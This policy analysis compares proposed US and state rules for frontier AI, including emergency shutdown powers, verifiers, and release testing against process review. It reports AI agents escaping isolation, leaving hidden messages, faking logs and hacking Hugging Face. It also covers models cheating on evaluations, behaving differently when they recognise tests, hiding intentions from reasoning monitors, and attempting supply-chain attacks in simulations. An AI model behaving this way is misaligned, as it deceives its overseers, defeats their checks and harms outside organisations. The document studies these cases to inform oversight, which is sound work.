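The company can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. That standard favours the government. So the company could lose 45 days, slightly more than the six weeks its own safety staff had asked for, before a judge looked at the evidence.

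A company that breaks an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks one faces up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by giving the model a little extra training.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue. Possible triggers include warning signs, such as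 a model concealing its abilities or trying to evade a shutdown order, as well as 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which are much lower thresholds than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Lieu and Moran would also require developers to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models. An order to do so is of little use if nobody at the company knows how to carry it out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this point about several recent proposals, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure or knows what evidence would trigger it.

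### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers examine how each company manages its risks and must decide whether it achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. To apply that test, a verifier must make the same estimates of benefit and risk that a regulator would have to make when reviewing the release itself.

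In the earlier example, the March release was worth $50 million to the company and $80 million to its users, and carried a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Three competent verifiers could study the same company and disagree:

| | Benefits | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | $130 million | 0.1% | $100 million | Adequate |
| Verifier B | $130 million | 0.15% | $150 million | Inadequate |
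| Verifier C | $90 million | 0.1% | $100 million | Inadequate |

Verifiers A and B differ by one chance in two thousand over a probability that nobody can measure. Verifier C accepts A's probability but leaves out $40 million of benefits that users could have got from a competitor's model. The bill doesn't settle whether C is right to leave them out. None of these disagreements is about the company's procedures.

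A release can also pass the test when waiting would be better. Six more weeks of testing would halve the expected harm to $50 million. If the delay cost the company $10 million and its users another $10 million, the net benefit would rise from $30 million to $60 million. Verifier A would still find the March date acceptable, because the test doesn't require the company to take every precaution worth its cost.

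The test also allows more danger as models become more useful. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits could pass with a 9% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster. The test sets no limit on the chance of catastrophe, though most people would expect a minimum safety standard to set one. Its result also doesn't depend on whether the people who bear the risk share in the benefits.

The verifier can apply this test without knowing about bargains inside the company. But it probably can't credit the company for funding safety research in exchange for the early date, since only the model's benefits count under the bill.

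The bill also partly blocks the "marginal risk" argument. A developer can discount dangerous information that the public could find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another company's general-purpose model. There may be a loophole, because the bill covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's chatbot has already made that help available.

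Verifiers will make these judgments under pressure from both the companies they review and the government. Each company chooses its own verifier, and few companies are large enough to need one, so losing one client could hurt a verifier's business. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company failed to act. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct.

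### Keeping developers from writing the standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to make the central judgment itself. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says developers should contribute expertise to safety standards but must not write the standards that bind them. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged Senate leaders to adopt this principle.

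Developers would still write their own frameworks under ARI's plan, but the regulator would define what makes a framework adequate and revise that definition regularly. The standards would cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. If one developer showed that a stronger protection was practical, the regulator could require it of everyone. That would stop careless companies from determining how much protection is expected, though it might discourage a company from revealing a costly protection it would rather not have to keep.

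ARI distinguishes between checking that a company follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually take over most of the first task, but the government would never delegate the second. Because there is no healthy market for verification yet, government examiners would do both at first, with standing teams like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Later, each developer would face one examination by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. If enough good verifiers emerged, the government would assign a second verifier in place of most of its own examinations. Developers would pay through a fund that the regulator controls.

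The two plans place the final decision differently:

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether safety measures are adequate? | A private verifier that the developer chooses | The government |
| Who can stop a model in an emergency? | The Secretary of Commerce | A senior official named in the law |
| Who has to go to court? | The company, once the order is final | The government, within 72 hours |
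| What must the court find to uphold the order? | That it is lawful and not arbitrary | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |

ARI gives the government more control over ordinary safety standards but less freedom in an emergency. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. In that case, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit.

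ARI's division of labour is more convincing than the FRONTIER Act's, because deciding how much catastrophic risk the public should accept is a political judgment, and voters can't remove a private verifier. But ARI's approach depends on the government hiring people who understand frontier models, in competition with the companies that build them. ARI thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't maintain enough staff to examine every developer continuously.

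### Would the power come too late?

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that under the bill the government can "see a lot, but still only act on large events". Developers must report four kinds of critical incident, three of which need not involve any harm. The Secretary could therefore learn that a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but lack the grounds to stop the model.

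How often this would happen depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk qualifies even if the catastrophe is not close. On a broad reading, a model that can help an amateur make a weapon creates a present risk as soon as amateurs can use it. A cautious court might want evidence that somebody was about to try to make one. Congress could reduce the doubt by listing test results that are enough to justify an order.

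The 72-hour limit also starts only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the danger appears. If a danger arises at a random time and the verifier notices it only when preparing a six-monthly report, the delay averages three months. Smaller developers have no verifier.

Delay matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because the government can't recall them. The Secretary can restrict a model before its release, but the bill lets a developer publish its safety report on release day, so the government might not know in time to act. Requiring companies to give 30 days' notice before publishing a powerful model's weights would help, and they wouldn't need permission to proceed. A combined system could go further and require approval only for publishing weights.

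To make companies stop before an emergency, ARI would require each framework to state the conditions under which the developer halts development or deployment. If the adequacy of a safeguard were in dispute, the developer would wait until the dispute was resolved.

### How routine review could turn into approval

That last rule would bring ARI's plan close to approval regulation. An examiner who disputed the March model's filters could hold up the release for as long as the dispute lasted. ARI would need to set a deadline for resolving such disputes, or an ordinary examination could delay a company longer than an emergency order would.

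The FRONTIER Act has no such rule, but the threat of an order could have a similar effect. Suppose an official calls the company and asks it to wait two weeks. The company thinks the request is unjustified but knows that refusing could lead to a 45-day order that it can't contest in court. If each day of delay costs the same, it should agree whenever it thinks the chance of an order is above 14/45, or about 31%. It might agree at lower odds, because the same department licenses its verifier and sets the requirements for its framework.

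The bill's protections also don't cover a request made by phone that the company accepts. For a final order, the Secretary has to put the reasons in writing, publish the order and notify Congress within three days. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

The bill tries to prevent federal officials from bypassing its procedure. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any attempt. But a company that has agreed to wait has little reason to sue, and an official could cite a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign spies.

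Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or change a release, report it within three days, and either issue an order or drop the request within a week. Officials could still warn a company about a weakness in its filters, which is one benefit of having examiners. If the record showed that officials had asked for delays to eight of the last ten major releases, Congress would know it had created an approval system and could decide whether to give it proper deadlines and appeals.

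## What a regulator can learn from examining a single release

An official who approves a release, blocks it or asks for a delay has to judge how dangerous the model is. Supporters of decision-by-decision review think good testers can do this in the weeks around a release, while supporters of process review doubt it. By late 2026, British and American officials had tested enough models to provide evidence for both sides.

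### What government testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly test models that developers agree to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US government since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May.

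The testers have had their clearest successes with safeguards. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had given both institutes non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government testers found several ways past the filters, including some that worked on almost any request, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen them. The developers had missed these weaknesses even though they knew the filters far better than any official did. But they were sharing the filters to get help, and a company that expected the testers to recommend refusing a release might share less.

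AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, 2026, using simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to learn what the model would attempt without them. In 29.2% of the simulations, Astra tried to tamper with outside software that other programs rely on, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models made such attempts less often.

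A regulator couldn't approve or refuse Astra on that figure alone, because customers get the model with its filters on. If the filters stopped 95% of these attacks, one would get through in about 1.5% of runs, and that would fall to about 0.03% if they stopped 99.9%. The regulator would need a separate test of the filters and a limit to compare the result with.

It is unclear whether AISI's test changed the release. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that summer, but it attributes this to a security incident in July and to its own findings about Astra's abilities. There is better evidence of a late change in November, when OpenAI's own tests showed that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company adjusted what the models would refuse.

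Officials can also change a release without publishing a test result. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House on its next model's capabilities and planned a limited rollout. The administration's request shows that officials were worried, but not that they had judged the danger correctly.

Voluntary access can also disappear. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* describes a report in which a UN scientific panel warned that most other countries couldn't run such tests even if they had access.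 The American review may also leave out models that anyone can download, even though nobody can recall them once they are published. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the review would cover only models whose developers keep control of them.

### Why a good test result may mislead

Testers can miss what a model is able to do. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in two groups of its exercises, compared with 94% and 85% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On December 1, almost three months after the release, AISI announced that Astra had solved its hardest exercise, a simulated company network that security reviewers had checked and that had no planted weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2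 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models had their filters off.

The two tests differ, and the evaluators didn't share a definition of "well-defended", so both results can be right. But an official who had seen only Irregular's result might have concluded that well-defended networks were safe from Astra, a model OpenAI had placed at its own "Critical" level two days before releasing it. Ziosi and colleagues blame the speed of technical change for a general lack of stable scientific consensus about managing these risks. A regulator would still have to choose its tests without that consensus.

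A single test can give very different results depending on how the evaluator scores it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and access to the model's written reasoning, but kept the right to approve what METR published. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. If METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. If a law required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 100 hours, whether it covered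 Sol could depend on a scoring rule that the legislature had probably never considered.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, though the summary of its system card gives no rate. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores from a model that is better at spotting tests "indicate we are losing ground".

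Suppose a model breaks its rules in 20% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see it break the rules in 4% of tests. If its successor recognises 90% of tests and testers again see 4%, the successor must be breaking its rules in 40% of real tasks, twice as many as before. Real models are less consistent than this, and nobody knows the true recognition rates.

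Testers try to estimate how often a model notices it is being tested by looking for remarks about this in its written reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol made such remarks far less often than GPT-5.5. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concluded that Astra could hide its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning, at least when testers told it to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at this in some tests.

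Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a target because it expects nobody to be hurt, so the 29.2% figure could overstate what Astra would do outside a simulation. Even so, a bad result shows that the model has the ability and will sometimes use it. A good result is harder to interpret, because the model could be safe or could have recognised the test. Release review is therefore better at finding reasons to refuse a model than reasons to approve it. This is a problem for approval regulation if the company must prove that its model is safe, which is why supporters want a full safety case as well as test scores.

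Rare behaviour is even harder to find. After OpenAI's incident in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. At that rate, a regulator who ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 3% chance of seeing one. But the cases involved an outside company's test environment, so a regulator who knew which environments to check would do better than one who sampled at random.

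### A model that OpenAI never planned to release

Even a perfect test before release would not have covered the main model in OpenAI's July incident. During training and then in cybersecurity tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around the restrictions meant to isolate them, left messages for one another and broke into other companies' systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for most of this. The company gives its account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert on June 27:

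| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for other agents and reached the internet without permission | A team saw some of this in late May |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal service | After an alert, staff on call traced the activity to the agents' message board and let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff repaired and rebuilt it without understanding what the messages meant, and testing resumed |
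| July 8–12 | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had yet connected the break-in with OpenAI's tests |
| July 13–19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on July 19 led to an investigation |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked its agents to it on July 20, about eight weeks after one of OpenAI's teams first saw signs of trouble. In a letter telling OpenAI to stop such tests, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues alleged that the company found out only after Hugging Face did. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

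The agents were trying to cheat. They had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems discussed on the message board during the intrusion. OpenAI thinks one cause was its agents' reluctance to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. It later found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model. A regulator waiting for a release would not have seen the choice of problems or the trend in training.

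GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part by copying some private test data from Hugging Face. According to its system card, OpenAI had found before the release that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though at low rates. This finding was a fair warning about the model's tendencies, but it was little help in predicting what many agents would do when working together, with reduced safeguards, on problems they couldn't solve.

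A law could require regulators to approve some decisions before a release, such as using a powerful new model internally or running tests with reduced safeguards. But a regulator granting a permit in May would have relied on OpenAI's belief that its isolation worked. The most important decision may have been the June 27 decision to let the test continue, which the staff on call had to make before any regulator could have reviewed it.

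Process reviewers look for failures like the one on June 27. A team had seen the messages in May and the staff on call had traced them in June, yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the message board existed. An examiner could have asked who receives such alerts, who can stop a test and whether earlier sightings reach the people handling a new problem.

But the examiner would have needed to ask at the right time. If she visited every six months, there would be about a 30% chance of a visit falling in the eight weeks between the first sighting and OpenAI's discovery. METR had assessed OpenAI's internal agents in February and March, before the first message. An examiner based permanently at OpenAI would have been there, but she would still have had to see the importance of something that OpenAI's own staff thought minor. The company measured the rise in cheating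 with monitoring it improved after the incident, so she couldn't have read those results in June.

Developers can also limit what an examiner looks at afterwards. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together. The May sighting and the June alert, which are more informative about how the company made decisions, fell outside those dates. OpenAI gave its own account of both, but an examiner with legal powers could have chosen the dates and questioned the staff on call.

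Government testing carries some of the same danger. From July 25 to July 28, days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in AISI's tests took unauthorised action on the live internet. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's count of 19 instances in 122 attempts, some aimed at real people and organisations. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The unauthorised attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. For its later test of Astra, AISI simulated the whole environment, which is safer but may be easier for a model to recognise as simulated.

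### What developers could disclose about internal deployment

A regulator can't ask good questions about a model it has never heard of. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the systems that run other models. They include models that the public can also use, because what matters is the work a model does and the access it has. Their list has four parts:

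| Subject | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones; its scores on tests of AI research; the share of computing power that internal models use |
| Use | Which tasks it does; how long it runs without a person directing it; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model; whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors |
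| Governance | Who may use the model; which uses the company forbids; what it plans to do if the model behaves worryingly |

The developer would report test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would publish summaries and give regulators or trusted outsiders the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has risks. A competitor might learn about a new training run and speed up its own, and attackers, or a misaligned model, could use a description of the safeguards to get around them. They think confidential reporting would address most of these risks, but the developer would still face the embarrassment of admitting that nobody checks much of a model's work.

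Some items on the list would have helped an examiner at OpenAI in June, who would have known that an unreleased model existed and could have asked about its safeguards. But most of the answers come from the company, which can describe only what its staff have noticed. OpenAI might have described its alert system accurately that month without revealing the message board. Outsiders need to test the answers too. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

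### How to find out which review catches more

The public record doesn't show which kind of review finds more problems. Government testers found holes in companies' filters, but no examiner had first checked how the companies designed them, so a good process review might have led the companies to the same holes. OpenAI's staff missed a warning in a model that no release reviewer would have seen, but no outside examiner found the warning in time either.

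A regulator could find out by sending two teams to the same releases. One would test the model and its safeguards. The other would read the company's records and interview its staff. Neither would see the other's work, and each would seal its verdict before the release. Six months later, a third group would count the models that turned out to have a serious flaw. Suppose there were 8 among 40 releases:

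| | Examiners of the process raised the alarm | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Testers raised the alarm | 2 | 3 |
| They did not | 2 | 1 |

The testers caught three flaws that the examiners missed, and the examiners caught two that the testers missed. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck, but using only one team would have left some flaws undetected. The regulator would also have to count false alarms among the other 32 models, because a team that objected to everything would catch every flaw. The regulator should also include some models that companies use only internally, or the comparison would leave out cases like OpenAI's.

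Collecting forty major releases could take years. Planting faults is quicker. A company could train a model to have a hidden dangerous behavior, or hide a mishandled warning in its logs, and then compare what the model's testers find with what the examiners of its records find. The results would be strong evidence for release review if testers found most of the hidden behaviors when the company's records looked perfect, and for process review if examiners found the hidden warnings while the model passed every test. The results would probably overstate both teams' ability, since people can only plant the kinds of faults that somebody has already thought of.

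## Whether process laws for AI change what developers do

Several governments have made parts of process review compulsory without waiting for experiments like these. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice with many of the same duties. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether such rules will improve companies' decisions or only their paperwork.

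### What the laws require

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it chooses safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company. The developer decides what to promise, but it must keep its promises and may not mislead the public about whether it has. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

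State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to reach similar goals through transparency and reporting.

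New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, ended up close to SB 53. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), the law makes Illinois the only American jurisdiction to require an independent audit of a developer's safety practices.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories write down what level of risk they will accept and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find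 anyone qualified.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, compares these rules in detail. They differ most in who checks the company:

| | Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | Who checks the company? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The state; an outside audit is optional | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
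| New York's RAISE Act | The company | The state; an outside audit is optional | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | An independent auditor | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | The company at first, but the European Commission can object | The Commission's AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

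None of the three state laws limits how dangerous a released model may be. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final amendments removed that ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind the blueprint for federal regulation, preferred the June version. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a law should give the public some recourse against a company that fails to protect it.

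The penalties also differ. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, the March release was worth $50 million to the company, so a $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would take only 2% of the gain. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in sales, the maximum would be $900 million.

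Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose those fines. It can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Europe therefore already has a version of the combined approach, with process duties for all the developers it covers and a power to intervene against individual models.

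On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by then. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked outsiders. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such cases because it exempts research.

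Europe's reporting duty has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on how one reads a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

### Provisions that lawmakers removed

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that the people who design a procedure shape its results. California's legislature, for example, added mandatory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed them, so a company now only has to disclose whether it used one. New York removed a similar requirement, along with whistleblower protections, after fierce opposition.

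SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments limited the protection to employees in critical safety roles, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who found a problem in another team's work might not be covered. Lawmakers also limited a duty to report hacking to cases where someone suffered physical harm, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

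### What the frameworks commit companies to

A law that makes a company follow its own framework can be only as demanding as that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers shortly before SB 53 took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. It gave each company a score on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and reasons.

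Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the industry could have improved a good deal without developing new practices.

The gap was widest for governance, the part that matters most to a process reviewer. A framework combining the best practices would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

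Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. If the March company promised to test its filters "as appropriate", an inspector could confirm that it ran some tests but would have trouble showing that it ran too few.

The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a score of 34% doesn't show how safe a company's models are. A company with a short framework would score badly however careful it was, and could score well by promising things it never did. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and other graders might have scored the same text differently. The criteria are open to dispute too, since they adapt an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's own authors.

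Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and OpenAI has been rewriting its own, so the study is now most useful as a record of where the industry stood before the laws applied.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI disputes the group's claim that it violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

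OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if its High cybersecurity rating comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

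The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release if it was unclear. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

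The two sides therefore disagreed about the meaning of a clause and about a fact:

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |
| OpenAI's reading | OpenAI kept to its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |

OpenAI complied only if it is right on both points. A regulator could settle what the framework means by reading it and asking when OpenAI's staff first interpreted it that way. If they did so in December, the company applied a rule it already had, but if they did so after the test results arrived, it may have fitted the rule to the model. The published documents show only that OpenAI issued the clarification when it released the model.

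The question of fact is harder to settle by looking at procedure. OpenAI said the model had been through its full testing and governance process, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgment about autonomy. An examiner could verify all of that and still not know whether the substitute tests were any good. Bazelon and Leventhal's disagreement applies again here, and only Leventhal's approach would help.

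The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no case over the release. Anyone bringing a case would face some legal uncertainty because, as Stelling and colleagues note, nobody has settled what counts as violating a framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, and if a court accepted any plausible interpretation the company offered, ambiguous wording in the company's framework would protect it.

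The stakes were also fairly low, since OpenAI could have amended the clause before the release and published its reasons. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that SB 53 requires little more of a company than adopting a plan of its choice and being honest about it. But under the law, a complaint about a broken promise became an allegation of a violation that could bring a fine. A small watchdog group could also compare the framework and the safety report within days because both were public.

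### Weaker commitments

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them vaguer over time without a clear justification. They point out that if a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework contained two changes that look like retreats. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, and said it would handle persuasion through rules on how its models behave and what customers may use them for. It also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger.

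In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, citing competition from less careful developers. SB 53, which was already in force, requires a company to explain such a change but does not stop it from making one.

A weaker commitment can be honest. If Anthropic had concluded that it would not stop while others went ahead, keeping the old promise would have misled the public. But SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking commitments and not for failing to make them. If the March company promises that outside experts will test every major release for six weeks, and expects to miss that target once in ten releases, fines of up to $1 million per miss would cost it up to $100,000 per release on average. It would also get some bad publicity, while a promise of "appropriate" outside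 testing would cost it nothing.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that fear of penalties led it to weaken its framework, and OpenAI made its changes before SB 53 was finalized. Precise promises can also help a company recruit safety researchers or win cautious customers. Still, a legislature that wants firm commitments probably has to specify some of them itself.

### An incident that SB 53 did not cover

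SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody was hurt. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a State Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

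The official's reading is open to question. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked some of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Someone could therefore argue that this was the fourth kind of incident, but they would still have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No court has considered the point. The broader duty to report hacking, which lawmakers narrowed in 2025, might have avoided the argument. Wiener told Mission Local that he thinks SB 1047 would have covered the incident too.

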